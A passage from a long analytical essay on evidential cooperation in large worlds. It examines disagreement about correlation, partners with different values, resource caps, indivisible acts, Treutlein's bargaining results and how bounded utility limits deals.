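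Suppose that after Alice pays, they learn what Bob did. Both had predicted 90% and disagreed only about what would happen if she refused, so the outcome favours neither of them. If she had refused, they could not have tested the 90% estimate. With a partner in a distant part of the universe, they would never learn what the partner did.

Ordinary questions about what might have been are easier, because someone who knew the laws of physics could, in principle, calculate what would have followed if a coin had landed the other way. But if Alice's algorithm is deterministic, one of her two options was mathematically impossible, although she couldn't know which. Asking what Bob would have done if she had taken that option is like asking whether Fermat's last theorem would be true if the second digit of π were 9. Neither answer can be calculated, because both questions suppose that mathematics itself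 is different.

This supports a stronger claim than that people's probabilities depend on their experience: two capable reasoners could agree on every fact that anyone can check and still disagree about influence. Influence depends on what would happen if someone took an option that nobody takes, and they could disagree about that. If they disagree about a mathematical fact, however, they can expect to converge, since one of them is wrong and will eventually find out.

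Such a disagreement can also sustain itself. Suppose Alice considers making a commitment that she hopes Bob will like. She judges his algorithm by her own methods and expects him to respond badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob, judging by his own methods, was sure that he would have reciprocated. They fail to cooperate, and neither prediction is proved false because Alice never makes the commitment. Agents that use logical induction can remain stuck like this forever if they start with unlucky assumptions, even while their beliefs about actual mathematics become arbitrarily accurate. They could escape by occasionally experimenting with random actions, but this would lose them some value and could disrupt good arrangements as well as bad ones, and distant agents would not see the result.

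According to Aumann's agreement theorem, two agents who start from the same prior probabilities cannot have common knowledge that they disagree. Finnveden therefore suspects that a known and lasting disagreement about correlation would require different priors, not just different evidence. We should expect different priors if no outcome ever corrects these estimates.

A deal is still possible when the two sides disagree about the probability of H, as it was when Alice gave it 4% and Bob gave it 0.25%, provided that both know they disagree. If each can turn $1 into $200 for the other, any payment from Bob of 12.5 to 50 cents in return for Alice's dollar suits both. But if Alice assumes that Bob shares her 4%, equal payments of $1 seem natural to her, although that is twice the most he would pay. If Bob assumes that she shares his 0.25%, he concludes that she would need at least $2 and that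 no deal exists.

### Settling the disagreement by track record

Alice and Erin could average their estimates of 0.6 and 0.05 to get 0.325, which would make paying 2.5 cents worse than not paying. But they have no reason to think the average is nearer the truth than either estimate.

A more ambitious proposal is to compare the methods behind the estimates. People use the same methods for questions that never get an answer as for questions that do, so Alice and Erin could test their methods on many other problems about algorithms and trust whichever predicts better. With logical inductors, they could take the most successful betting strategies from both markets. It would be better still to run all the strategies in a single market from the start, so that each competes against all the others, but this would take much more computation.

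This would expose anyone with generally poor judgement about algorithms. It would not help if both methods did equally well on every question with an answer, and those are the cases that make influence look subjective. Even if one method clearly did better, it would be worth trusting only if skill on questions with answers carried over to questions without them. People often make assumptions like that, but they can usually find out later whether they were right. A method experienced enough to judge how the two algorithms are related might also have worked out what Bob is going to do, and then Alice's choice would be no evidence about his.

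The proposal suits colleagues who want to agree on a single p for their own side, but Alice and a distant Bob can't pool their methods or compare scores. Each would have to guess what the pooled method would conclude, using the same judgements they disagree about.

Agents might agree anyway, because some judgements, such as that a near-copy will probably do what one does oneself, are so useful for prediction that most capable reasoners should arrive at them. A researcher who developed the subjectivity argument put a 20% chance on such disagreements preventing superintelligent agents from cooperating, if cooperation were their only aim. However, as algorithms become more complex, the number of conditional questions grows much faster than the number of observations, so agents may check a shrinking share of their answers against experience. Agreement is most likely for near-copies, but ECL mostly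 depends on partners who are less similar.

### Partners with the wrong values

DiGiovanni's objection about relative influence is that agents correlate much more with those who share their values. He applies it to humans and early AI systems, and thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too. This difference in correlation would lower both c₁/s₁ and c₂/s₂ in the deal condition.

The objection is especially damaging when a deal depends on H, because strong correlation could also hold only within each group. Suppose H has a probability of 1% and a is 0.001, so a G of 1.21 is enough. Now add a 9% chance that everyone's choices perfectly match those of their own kind but are no evidence about the other group's. Average own-kind influence rises from about 0.011 to about 0.101, influence over the other group stays at 0.01, and G has to exceed about 102. This calculation extends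 the large-world condition and is not DiGiovanni's own. The deal can therefore become far harder while p stays at 1%, if matching only one's own kind is much more likely than matching everyone.

A 2023 critique by Jim Buhler, which he has since said may not reflect his current views, gives a reason to expect that pattern. He argues that two agents' choices will match only if they have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence about whether they match. Human reasoning is unstable. Alice might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or who presented it, so two versions of her on different days might fail to match.

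He thinks that when two minds do match, a common origin is a much more likely explanation than coincidence, just as two animals that look and behave alike are usually related. Minds with a common origin tend to share values, so most of the distant agents who match Alice would already want what she wants, and she would have no reason to trade with them.

The instability of human reasoning does not by itself rule out a deal in a large world, because it could weaken all of Alice's influence equally and leave her relative influence unchanged. Buhler's objection depends on the claim about common origins, which implies that Alice loses influence over others but keeps it over her own kind.

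He also argues that Alice cannot predict what her remaining partners value. An agent with different values would have come to match her by some narrow, peculiar route, so its values need not resemble those of cooperators in general. This reduces G, because Alice can do little for partners whose wishes she doesn't know. Suppose each side has a 10% chance of guessing correctly what the other values, and a wrong guess does nothing. Each side's leverage falls to a tenth, and a G of 10,000 becomes an effective 100. If a wrong guess does as much harm as a correct one does good, each side must guess correctly more than half the time to help the other on average. Otherwise, the deal isn't worth making at any value of p. Buhler expects Alice would more often be a "sucker" than a beneficiary.

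He concedes that the gains could still be large if an enormous number of agents match Alice, however small the fraction with different values. This concession matters less than it seems to, because the numbers of agents drop out of the deal condition. The reason the fraction is small matters more. If agents with other values are merely rare, the terms of the deal can adjust, but if they are common and seldom match her, only a large G will help.

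Defenders of ECL reply that Alice can commit to promoting the combined values of whoever she turns out to be cooperating with, without yet knowing what those values are. She or her successors can work out the details when they know more. The idea is simple enough to occur to many different agents, who would be in similar positions when considering it even if their later actions had nothing in common. Defenders also hope that the partners' values will be typical of a larger group that is easier to learn about, such as evolved species. On this view, ignorance reduces the expected value of cooperating, but not to zero.

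The reply assumes that agents can make such a commitment, and a critic has questioned whether people can. Intending to help doesn't ensure that one's future self will help. That future self will face a choice about a particular sacrifice, and making it will be evidence mainly about others who face a similar choice, not about those who once considered the general commitment. People could try to bind themselves by changing their values, perhaps by living among people with different ones. But it would be rash to do anything irreversible because of such an uncertain argument, and the more specific the measures become, the fewer agents are in the same position. So for people, the commitment addresses the doubt about G but introduces a new doubt about influence.

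### When p is only a range

Alice may be unwilling to say that p is 1%, and able to say only that it lies between 0.1% and 5%. A single number is still a reasonable ideal if she is unsure which algorithm Bob follows, since a survey of algorithms would supply one, but there is nothing to survey if she is unsure about the method. She must still either pay or refuse, so she will act as if p were on one side of the threshold, as a defender of sharp probabilities could point out. But that doesn't tell her which side to choose.

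She can still use a threshold rule when her whole range for p falls on one side of the threshold. With a single partner who has the same range, a deal is worth making for every p in the range if G is above 1,000,000, and for none if G is below 400. Between those values, she can't settle the question with this rule. The formula squares p, so a fiftyfold range for p becomes a 2,500-fold range for G.

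In a large world, how much it matters that Alice doesn't know p precisely depends on a. If a is 0.001, the same range for p puts the required G between 1.04 and 4, so she can often decide with only a rough estimate of p. If a is 0.2, the required G is between 23 and about 40,000. But her estimate of a depends on similar judgements and may be no more precise than her estimate of p.

A low probability doesn't make vagueness harmless either. Suppose Alice would gain a sure 20 units of value by refusing, and p is exactly 1%. She doesn't know what her partners value, so she can say only that cooperating would be worth between a loss of 50 million units and a gain of 100 million if H is true, and nothing if H is false. The expected value of cooperating is then anywhere between minus 500,000 and plus one million units. The sure 20 units hardly matter next to that range, so her decision depends almost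 entirely on what she doesn't know about the stakes if H, an unlikely hypothesis, is true.

The problem is hardest when the range for p includes zero. If p has a single positive value, however small, a large enough G makes the deal worthwhile for an agent with linear value. But no G makes it worthwhile when p is zero. If Alice judges each option by the least favourable value of p, she will therefore never pay. If she allows herself any option that is best for some value in the range, a large G permits her to pay but doesn't require it.

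That freedom creates a problem for evidential cooperation. If Alice has no reason to prefer either option and just picks one, her pick may be poor evidence about Bob's, even if their reasoning matched up to that point. To keep whatever influence she has, she needs a way of choosing that Bob would also find compelling.

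## Limited resources and deals that cannot be divided

Even if Alice and Bob agree on a probability for H, a deal may require more resources than one of them has. Under Finnveden's condition, c₁ × c₂ × G > 1, Bob can scale up his part by any positive factor, so if Alice is doubtful, she can always ask for a larger contribution. But Bob may not have enough resources to provide it. Finnveden doesn't consider such limits, so the thresholds for capped deals below are new, though most follow from his conditions in a line or two. Value stays linear throughout, and only the resources are limited.

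### A cap on what Bob can send

Suppose that Alice has an influence of 0.01 over Bob, and Bob has an influence of 0.5 over Alice. Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $300, while each dollar Bob pays gives Alice only $1. A deal exists because 0.01 × 0.5 × 300 = 1.5, which is greater than 1. Alice needs more than $100 in return for her dollar, and Bob will pay up to $150, which is half of $300.

Suppose Bob has only $50, which is enough to pay for a third of Alice's dollar but not all of it. If Alice puts in 33.3 cents, Bob receives $100, and his transfer must be between $33.30 and $50. At $40, Alice expects to gain about 7 cents (1% of $40, minus her 33.3 cents) and Bob expects to gain $10.

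Alice could put in more than a third, but less than 50 cents, because at 50 cents she would need all of Bob's $50 just to break even. She could also put in much less. Shrinking both contributions by the same factor shrinks every gain and loss by that factor too, so terms that suit both sides at one size suit them at any smaller size. A cap on a divisible deal therefore limits its size without ruling it out.

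The deal can become very small, though. Alice's expected gain is at most her influence multiplied by Bob's $50, which is 50 cents if her influence is 1% and a two-hundredth of a cent if it is one in a million. Greater leverage on her side doesn't raise this limit. Even if one cent from Alice were worth a million dollars to Bob, he would still have only $50 to send her.

### Acts that come whole

Many sacrifices can't be scaled down. Someone can give away 1% of her income, but she can't train for 1% of a profession, and a legislature either passes a bill or rejects it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a companion to its introduction to the subject, considers people who could do the most for others through work that is neutral or even bad by their own values, or that means giving up something much better. It concludes that these people need to be especially confident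 that evidential cooperation works.

If Alice must pay her whole dollar or nothing, her side of the deal requires

p > l₁ / M

where p is her influence over Bob, l₁ is what her act costs her, and M is the most that Bob can deliver. With a cost of $1 and a maximum of $50, p has to be more than 2%. Alice's 1% is too low, and raising the benefit to Bob from $300 to $300,000 would not help.

The threshold also rises when both acts are indivisible, even if neither side is short of resources. Suppose Alice and Bob share the same p, and the deal would bring Alice 10 times what she gives up and Bob 1,000 times what he gives up, so G is 10,000. If either of them could adjust the terms, any p above 1% would be enough. If neither can, Alice needs p to be above 10%, however much Bob stands to gain.

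In a large world, an indivisible act can be worthwhile at a much lower p, because Alice weights its cost by her own-kind influence. Suppose the two groups are equally large, H is the only source of influence between them, and a is again her own-kind influence if H is false. Her condition becomes

p > a × l₁ / (M − (1 − a) × l₁)

With the same $1 and $50, the threshold is 2% if a is 1, about 0.4% if a is 0.2, and about 0.002% if a is 0.001.

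The relative sizes of the groups now matter too, because a cap stops a deal from being what Finnveden calls "arbitrarily lop-sided". In his paperclip example, if the groups are the same size, each stapler must give up more than two staples for every paperclip a clipper gives up. If clippers can't scale down their part and each stapler can spare only one staple, there is no deal. With ten staplers for every clipper, each stapler would need to give up only a tenth as much, and the deal would work again.

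If an act can't be divided, Alice might randomise instead. Treutlein allows players to randomise between actions, so an agent who can't perform a third of an act can perform all of it with probability one third. Alice could roll a die and pay her dollar only on a one or a two. On average she would pay 33.3 cents and Bob would receive $100, which is as good as the one-third deal for agents with linear value.

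If Alice rolls a one, however, she has to pay a whole dollar, and paying makes it only 1% more likely that Bob will send her $40. That increase is worth 40 cents to her, so she would do better to ignore the die. If she can foresee this, her plan to roll it is poor evidence that Bob will send anything. Treutlein's model avoids the problem by assuming that agents can commit to a compromise.

A large group can also follow a rule under which only some members act. CLR expects a good rule to recommend different things to different people, depending on what each is unusually well placed to do. If everyone follows the rule "switch careers if you would lose very little by it", the group as a whole makes a partial contribution, even though each member either switches or doesn't. The people who switch have a low l₁, so they also need less influence for switching to be worthwhile.

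### The cost of working out a deal

Some of the work a deal requires stays the same however small the deal is. Before Alice can help distant partners, she has to work out what they value, what she can do about it and what terms they would accept. Suppose this uses an amount F of her resources. Then even if she has to give Bob almost nothing, the deal is worth making only if p is more than F/M, because she can expect to receive at most p × M.

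She will usually have to give Bob something. In the example with Bob's $50, she must pay at least 33.3 cents for him to send all of it. With an influence of 1%, she values his $50 at 50 cents, which leaves less than 17 cents for working out the deal. If F were $1, she would need an influence of about 2.7%, with 2 percentage points covering F and the rest covering her payment to Bob.

F matters only when she is deciding whether to start thinking. Once she has done the thinking, she can't get F back, and whether to take the deal depends only on its terms. But the decision to start may be evidence about what others decide. Finnveden counts thinking a certain thought, or deciding by a certain method, as an action that agents can have in common, so an agent who judges the subject not worth an afternoon has some evidence that similar agents elsewhere judge it the same way.

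CLR suggests using simple rules to reduce this cost, because it regards consulting a detailed model of everyone's values for every decision as far too much effort for people. One such rule would be to help other value systems when the benefit is considerable and the sacrifice is small, and to avoid harming them for small gains. This reduces F, but it also reduces M, because partners who follow the same rule will miss many chances to help. The rule can still be worthwhile. If it cuts Alice's F from $1 to 10 cents and the most she can receive from $50 to $20, the minimum for p falls from 2% to 0.5%.

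The exchange is worse for people with unusual values. CLR is concerned that crude shortcuts predictably benefit popular and easily served values and neglect the rest. If the simple rule limited Alice's possible gain to $2, p would have to be above 5% for the exchange to be worth making.

### How the gains shrink as belief falls

So far, an agent has given up the same amount for each unit of help it provides. An agent with limited resources can usually provide the first units while giving up very little, but it gives up more for each further unit. Treutlein studied how this affects the gains from trade in a model with a vast number of players of two types. Each player divides a fixed stock of resources between its own type's values and the other type's. The returns on each player's resources diminish, but each type adds up what all the players produce for it, so value is still linear across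 the universe.

Suppose each player assigns probability b to any other player being of the other type, and 1 − b to that player being of the same type. Treutlein lowers b from one half to zero. He also argues that doubt about whether the other type reasons similarly enough to cooperate has the same effect as lowering b. The ratio b/(1 − b) therefore plays the same role as relative influence in Finnveden's condition, and Finnveden's guess of one third corresponds to b = 1/4.

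In Treutlein's first case, utility grows with the square root of the resources spent. A player who spends everything on its own type produces 1 unit of utility for it, and one who splits its resources equally produces about 0.71 for each type. More generally, the two outputs u₁ and u₂ must satisfy

u₁² + u₂² ≤ 1

The two types are in symmetric positions, so the natural compromise is for each to give the amount that makes both best off. With b at 1/4, each player spends 10% of its resources on the other type and produces about 0.95 for its own type and 0.32 for the other. Every player expects 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.32, or about 0.79, which is 5.4% more than the 0.75 it would expect if nobody cooperated.

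In the second case, utility grows with the logarithm of the resources spent, and each player has either 100 or a billion units of resources. The best compromise is for each player to spend a share b of its resources on the other type, if that share is more than one unit. The figures below come from Treutlein's formulas and give each player's gain as a percentage of the utility it would expect without cooperation.

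| Belief in the other type (b) | Square root | Logarithm, 100 units | Logarithm, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| 1/100 | 0.005% | no deal | 0.7% |

When b falls from 1/10 to 1/100, the gain in the square-root case falls by a factor of about 120. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", a term from earlier work on acausal trade. Each player thinks the others are less likely to be of a type that could help it in return, and responds by helping less. When b is 1/100, players spend about 0.01% of their resources on the other type, which produces about 1% of what they could do for it. Each player then expects 1% of the help it could receive, from 1% of the other players.

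With a billion units and logarithmic returns, the same fall in b cuts the gain by a factor of only about 13. A player who spends 1% of the units on the other type still spends ten million, whose logarithm is 78% of that of a billion. The help shrinks only slightly, so the gain falls roughly in line with the belief. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which reaching a deal at all matters far more to everyone than getting a larger share of it. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* also argues that the prospect of vastly greater resources weakens the incentive to fight over them.

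The gains therefore fall faster than the belief when both sides become more doubtful together and the amount of help worth giving depends heavily on how likely it is to be returned. If leverage were constant, the gains would stop once the belief fell low enough. Suppose each player could produce either 1 unit for its own type or 10 for the other. With b at 1/10, handing everything over would still bring a gain of 11%, but with b below 1/11 there would be no deal.

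In the square-root case there is no such cut-off, because a player can give a little help with almost no loss to its own type. Moving 1% of its resources produces 0.1 for the other type and loses only 0.005 for its own. There would be a cut-off again if working out the deal used up a fixed amount of resources. If it used up 1% of each player's resources, cooperation would be worthwhile only if relative influence were above about 10%. With logarithmic returns on a billion units, the cut-off would be only about 0.08%.

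These results can be applied to the strong-correlation hypothesis by replacing b/(1 − b) with relative influence, though Treutlein does not do this. Suppose H has a probability of 1% and is the only source of influence between the types. If a is 0.001, relative influence is about 0.91, and the square-root gain is about 35% of the value an agent gets from its influence over its own kind. If a is 0.2, the gain is about 0.1%. A deal is worth making in both cases, but in the second, working out the terms could easily use up more than the gain.

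### Dividing what remains

Distant agents also have to choose the same terms without communicating. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would have without a deal. It picks a deal in which two parties gain 3 each (a product of 9) over one in which they gain 5 and 1 (a product of 5). It leaves nobody worse off than without a deal, and the choice doesn't depend on the units in which each party measures utility. He also thinks the rule is simple enough for agents elsewhere to arrive at it themselves.

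Treutlein prefers it to a method that Oesterheld and CLR have both suggested, in which agents rescale everyone's utilities to have equal variance and then maximise the sum. He gives a two-player example where this method leaves one player 3 units better off and the other 1 unit worse off than if neither had cooperated. The second player would have no reason to take part, however strong its influence.

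In the table's examples, the two types are in mirror-image positions, so they gain equally. Treutlein also considers a case where three quarters of all players are type 1 and everyone knows it. With square-root returns and no cooperation, type 1 expects 0.75 and type 2 expects 0.25. His version of the solution raises each type's gain to the power of its prior probability before multiplying, which gives the more common type more weight. The result is about 0.92 for type 1 and 0.39 for type 2. With equal weights, the result would be about 0.88 and 0.48.

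The weights come from work by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in 1972. Without them, relabelling one type as two identical types would change the outcome, because that type would then have two factors in the product instead of one. The rare type still gains more in proportion to what it started with, at more than 50% compared with about 23% for the common type.

With three or more parties, some may prefer a deal that excludes the others. In a game that Finnveden describes, the first two players can each press a button that gives the other $3 and costs the presser and the third player $1 each. The third player can pay $1 to give the first two $1 each, and anyone can transfer money at face value. If all three take these actions, they gain $3 in total, and the Nash solution would give them $1 each. But the first two can get $2 each by cooperating only with each other, which costs the third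 player $2.

Treutlein shows that when payoffs are additive, there is always some outcome that no group could improve on by breaking away, if the group expects the worst from those it leaves out. But sometimes every such outcome leaves someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In Finnveden's game, the third player's best reason to help may be that the other two would then probably send something back, reducing its loss from $2 to $1.50.

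## Bounded utility: a limit on the size of a deal

Bob's $50 limited what he could send to Alice. If Alice has bounded utility, a similar limit applies however rich Bob is, because beyond some point she gains almost nothing by receiving more. This matters for deals that depend on the strong-correlation hypothesis, H, because an agent who gives H a small probability needs a large return to make up for it.

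A single function will do for all the calculations:

u(x) = B × (1 − e^(−x/B))

Here x is what Alice gains or loses from her present position, and B is the ceiling. The thresholds and best sizes below come from applying ordinary expected utility theory to this function, not from any published work on evidential cooperation.

If B is 1,000, a gain of one unit has a utility of almost exactly 1. A gain of 1,000 units has a utility of 632, a gain of 5,000 has a utility of 993, and no gain can have a utility above 1,000. Utility has no lower limit, and it falls faster as losses grow. A loss of 1,000 units has a utility of −1,718, and a loss of 5,000 has a utility of about −147,000.

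### Why a bigger promise stops helping

Suppose a deal costs Alice l and brings her a benefit of g if H is true and nothing if H is false. If she pays, she ends up with g − l with probability p, and with −l otherwise. If she refuses, she stays where she is, which has a utility of 0. Paying is therefore better if

p × u(g − l) + (1 − p) × u(−l) > 0

and putting in the function and rearranging gives

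p > (1 − e^(−l/B)) / (1 − e^(−g/B))

The table shows this threshold for a cost of one unit and a ceiling of 1,000.

| Benefit if H is true (g) | Threshold with linear value | Threshold with B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.05% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

For benefits well below the ceiling, the two thresholds nearly agree. As the benefit grows, the threshold with linear value keeps falling, but the threshold with the ceiling levels off at about 0.1%. This is because the denominator approaches 1, leaving a threshold of 1 − e^(−l/B), which is close to l/B when l is much smaller than B. The resulting rule, p > l/B, has the same form as the rule for an indivisible act when Bob's resources are capped, p > l/M, with Alice's ceiling B replacing M, the most that Bob can deliver.

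The ceiling also limits how much she should give up in a deal. At a probability of 1%, she should refuse to give up more than about 10 units, however large the possible gain. Even at 50%, the limit is about 693 units.

The formula assumes that Bob would not pay if H were false. His chance of paying anyway cancelled out with linear value, but it makes some difference with bounded utility. If he would pay 20% of the time when H is false, the threshold for the million-unit deal falls from 0.1% to about 0.08%. It falls because Alice may receive the million even if H is false, and she would then hardly miss the unit she gave up.

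A floor on utility would change the answer for large losses. Suppose utility flattened out at −1,000 for losses, as it does at 1,000 for gains. For a cost of one unit, the threshold would still be about 0.1%. For a cost of 5,000 units and an enormous benefit, it would fall from 99.3% to about 50%, and it would stay at about 50% even if the cost were 5 million. If Alice thought H was 60% likely, she would then stake any amount on it, provided the promised benefit was large enough.

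Most people who defend a ceiling would not want that result. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) associate a floor with extreme risk-seeking when outcomes are very bad, which they find especially implausible. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to achieve a nearly ideal future, gives an example. If a world were already close to the floor, a view with a floor could recommend a fifty-fifty gamble between adding any amount of suffering and adding just enough good to compensate for the existing suffering. Leaving out the floor avoids this but makes Alice extremely reluctant to risk large losses.

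### Dividing the deal

Suppose Alice can make the million-unit deal at a thousandth of its size, giving up 0.001 units for a benefit of 1,000 if H is true. Her threshold drops from 0.1% to about 0.00016%, close to the 0.0001% it would be if her utility were linear. If she shrinks the deal another thousandfold, the two thresholds are practically the same.

This happens because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. For small amounts,

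u(x) ≈ x − x²/(2B)

When Alice shrinks a deal a thousandfold, the first term shrinks a thousandfold and the second shrinks a millionfold. If the deal is small enough, only the first term matters, and she values it as an agent with linear value would. This holds for any function that is smooth and rising at her present position, such as the earlier x/(x + 100).

Shrinking the deal does not bring Alice's threshold close to the linear one if her utility function has a corner at her present position. For example, if she counted every loss from that position twice as heavily as an equal gain, her threshold would stay at about twice the linear one however small the deal was.

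To find the best size for a divisible deal, let t be the fraction that Alice takes on, so that she gives up t × l and receives t × g if H is true. Making the deal slightly larger helps her if H is true and hurts her if it is false. At the best size, these two effects balance:

p × (g − l) × e^(−t(g − l)/B) = (1 − p) × l × e^(tl/B)

Solving for t gives

t = (B/g) × ln[p(g − l) / ((1 − p)l)]

or the whole deal, if this comes to more than 1. The logarithm is positive when p(g − l) is greater than (1 − p)l, which simplifies to pg > l. That is exactly the condition under which an agent with linear value would accept the deal. A smooth bounded utility function therefore leaves Finnveden's condition for a divisible deal unchanged. It makes some of these deals smaller, and it rules out large deals that can't be divided.

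At a probability of 0.1%, the best size is about 0.7% of the million-unit deal. Alice gives up 0.007 units and receives about 6,900 if H is true. This smaller deal has an expected utility of 0.99, and no deal at that probability could be worth more than 1, which is 0.1% of the ceiling. The full deal is worth only 0.0005 to her, so she is almost indifferent between taking and refusing it. An agent with linear value would value the full deal at 999.

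The best size depends much more on the ceiling than on how likely H is. If Alice raises her probability for H from 0.1% to 10%, the best size grows only from 0.7% to 1.2% of the full deal. Doubling B doubles the best size.

Bob may have a ceiling too, in which case he and Alice have to agree on the size of the deal. In an earlier example with linear value, both gave H a probability of 2%, Alice could turn $1 into $10,000 for Bob, and any payment from him between $50 and $200 suited them both. Suppose instead that each has a ceiling of $1,000 and expects nothing from the other if H is false. Alice now needs at least $51 to contribute the full dollar, but Bob will pay at most $20, because $10,000 is worth little more to him than $5,000. If Alice contributes only one cent, Bob receives $100 and will pay up to $1.91, while she needs only 50 cents. They can still make a deal if she contributes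 less than about 39 cents.

As with the cap on Bob's resources, p has a minimum even when the deal is perfectly divisible, because working out a deal uses up a fixed amount of utility. Alice can expect to gain at most p × B, so if the work uses up one unit and her ceiling B is 1,000, p must be at least 0.1%.

### Many deals on one hypothesis

Alice can't get around the ceiling by replacing one large deal with a thousand small ones if they all depend on the same H. Suppose she gives up 0.001 units in each small deal and gains 1,000 if H is true. Considered alone, each deal is worth making if p is above 0.00016%. But the deals all succeed or fail together, so in total she gives up one unit and gains a million if H is true, just as in the single large deal. Making all of them is therefore worthwhile only if p is above 0.1%.

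The calculation for a single small deal starts from Alice's present position, so it is correct only for her first deal. If H is true, she receives the second benefit on top of the 1,000 units from the first deal, when she is closer to her utility ceiling, so it adds less utility. If H is false, she still bears the full cost of the second deal. Each deal she has already made multiplies the odds she needs for the next by about 2.7.

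| Small deals already made | Probability of H needed for one more |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00016% |
| 1 | 0.00043% |
| 4 | 0.0086% |
| 6 | 0.064% |
| 7 | 0.17% |
| 10 | 3.4% |

At a probability of 0.1%, she should make only seven of these deals, which matches the best size of 0.7%. At 0.01%, she should make five. If she judged each deal as if it were her first, she would accept all thousand at 0.01%, and together they would be worth about −0.9 to her.

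If each of the thousand deals instead depends on its own independent hypothesis, each with a probability of 0.01%, the deals have a total expected utility of about +60. Alice then has an almost 10% chance that at least one pays off, compared with 0.01% when they all depend on H. With this utility function, she can judge independent deals one at a time, because the result of one doesn't affect whether she should accept another.

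Evidential deals will often depend on the same hypothesis, because doubt about the method for judging correlations applies to every partner at once. Alice then doesn't reduce her risk by choosing partners in different galaxies or with different values. Spreading her contributions reduces the risk only if her doubt is about which algorithm each partner follows.

She also has an evidential reason to consider the deals together. If she accepts one small deal because of an argument, she will probably accept the next one like it for the same reason. Accepting the first deal is therefore evidence about how many she will accept in total, so she should ask how much she wants to commit to H overall.

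### A ceiling on one's own impact

Other agents may also be making deals on the same H. Whether their gains bring Alice closer to her ceiling depends on whether the ceiling limits the difference her own decision makes or the value of the whole universe.

In an evidential deal, "the difference her decision makes" has to include everything that Alice's choice is evidence for. If she counted only what she causes, she would be left with the loss of l by her own values, since the benefit comes from Bob, and counting only her own part of the universe would leave out his help too, because it arrives in his. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) separate an agent's direct causal impact from the difference between the outcome if she acts and the outcome if she does nothing. Someone who jumps into a pond ahead of a better rescuer has more direct impact than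 if she had stood back, but the child is worse off. Alice needs the comparison of outcomes, with Bob's help included.

If she counts all of that, a large world brings her closer to the ceiling. In the earlier case of a billion clippers and a billion staplers, cooperation brings a clipper a net gain of a billion units if H is true and a loss of a million if it is false. With linear value, the deal is worth making if the probability of H is above about 0.1%. This threshold is still about 0.1% if the clipper's ceiling is ten billion units, but it is about 9.5% if the ceiling is ten million. A clipper with the lower ceiling who gives H a probability of 1% should reject the full deal and favour one in which everybody contributes about 2.3% as much.

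Greaves and colleagues object that caution about one's own impact can conflict with concern for how well the world goes. In one of their examples, the world will contain 10 units of good if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. An agent can add 10 units in either case, making the totals 20 and 10. Or she can add nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, making the totals 10 and slightly more than 20. The second option is better for the world, because it has the same chance of a total of 10 and otherwise gives slightly more than 20 instead of exactly 20. But someone who is cautious about her own impact may prefer to add 10 for certain.

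A ceiling on impact makes this worse. Suppose the agent applies u to the amount she adds, and B is 10. Adding 10 for sure has a utility of 6.3, while a one-in-two chance of adding any amount, however large, has a utility of at most 5. She would therefore choose the sure 10 over a one-in-two chance of adding a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas note that Greaves and colleagues' objections to risk aversion also apply to views of this kind.

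In another of their examples, two agents, Rio and Renzo, can each choose a safe project or a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one of them succeeds. If both are cautious about their own impact, they choose the safe project, and together they save four lives and do some harm. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives without the harm.

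Evidential reasoning would help Rio and Renzo if they were near-copies. Each could treat his own choice as settling both, and on that view the risky project saves four lives for certain. Greaves and colleagues mention a similar escape, in which the members of a group are cautious about the difference they make together. But they ask why the group should include only these two rather than everyone, and they suspect that this leads back to caring about the world as a whole. An evidential agent could reply that her group consists of the agents whose choices match hers. But then who belongs to the group depends on whether H is true, which she doesn't know.

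There are ways to defend a ceiling on one's own impact. Greaves and colleagues conclude only that such preferences don't express pure benevolence, and they discuss whether a desire for a more meaningful life could justify them. That defence would fit evidential cooperation poorly, because someone who finds meaning in her own achievements may find little in evidence that strangers have achieved something. *Better difference-making views* proposes changes to the views themselves. One is to compare the worst outcome of acting with the worst outcome of doing nothing, and the best with the best, instead of matching outcomes by how the coin lands. In the coin example, the first option then adds 10 in both comparisons, while the second adds 10 in one and slightly more than 10 in the other, so the agent correctly chooses the second.

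### A ceiling on the value of the universe

Forethought considers it most natural to apply a ceiling to the value of the whole universe, which also fits the idea of benevolence in Greaves and colleagues. It argues that such a ceiling makes little practical difference. The universe is probably so large that anything people on Earth can do will change its total value by a tiny proportion, and the utility curve is nearly straight over such a small change.

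That argument needs an extra step for an evidential cooperator. If H is true, her choice is correlated with those of an enormous number of agents, and their combined effect might not be tiny. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of distant agents have never heard of superrationality. If the remaining 0.01% control a similar share of what matters, a deal among them might change the universe's value by about 0.01%. If the ceiling is comparable to the universe's total value, the utility curve would be almost straight over that range, and even indivisible deals would have nearly the same thresholds as with linear value. The ceiling would matter much more if cooperators controlled most of the universe's resources.

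But a great deal of value may already exist, which could leave little room below the bound for a deal to add more. Tarsney and Thomas point out in *Non Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that Earth alone has recently held trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals at any one time, and that its biosphere may be one of many. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would become trivial just because wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies long ago.

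With the exponential function used here, existing value doesn't change the thresholds if there is the same amount of it whether or not H is true. If B is 1,000 and 10,000 units of value already exist, every further gain or loss matters about 22,000 times less. This reduction applies equally to what Alice gives up and what she gains, so she should accept the same deals as she would with no existing value.

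This property means that Alice never becomes more willing to take a given gamble as she gets richer, which is hard to believe about money. Gelman (2005) considered someone who, at every level of wealth, is indifferent between a sure $10 and a 55% chance of $20. A reader commented that such preferences imply an exponential utility function and lead to absurd predictions. For example, this person would take a sure $10 over an 18% chance of any sum, however large.

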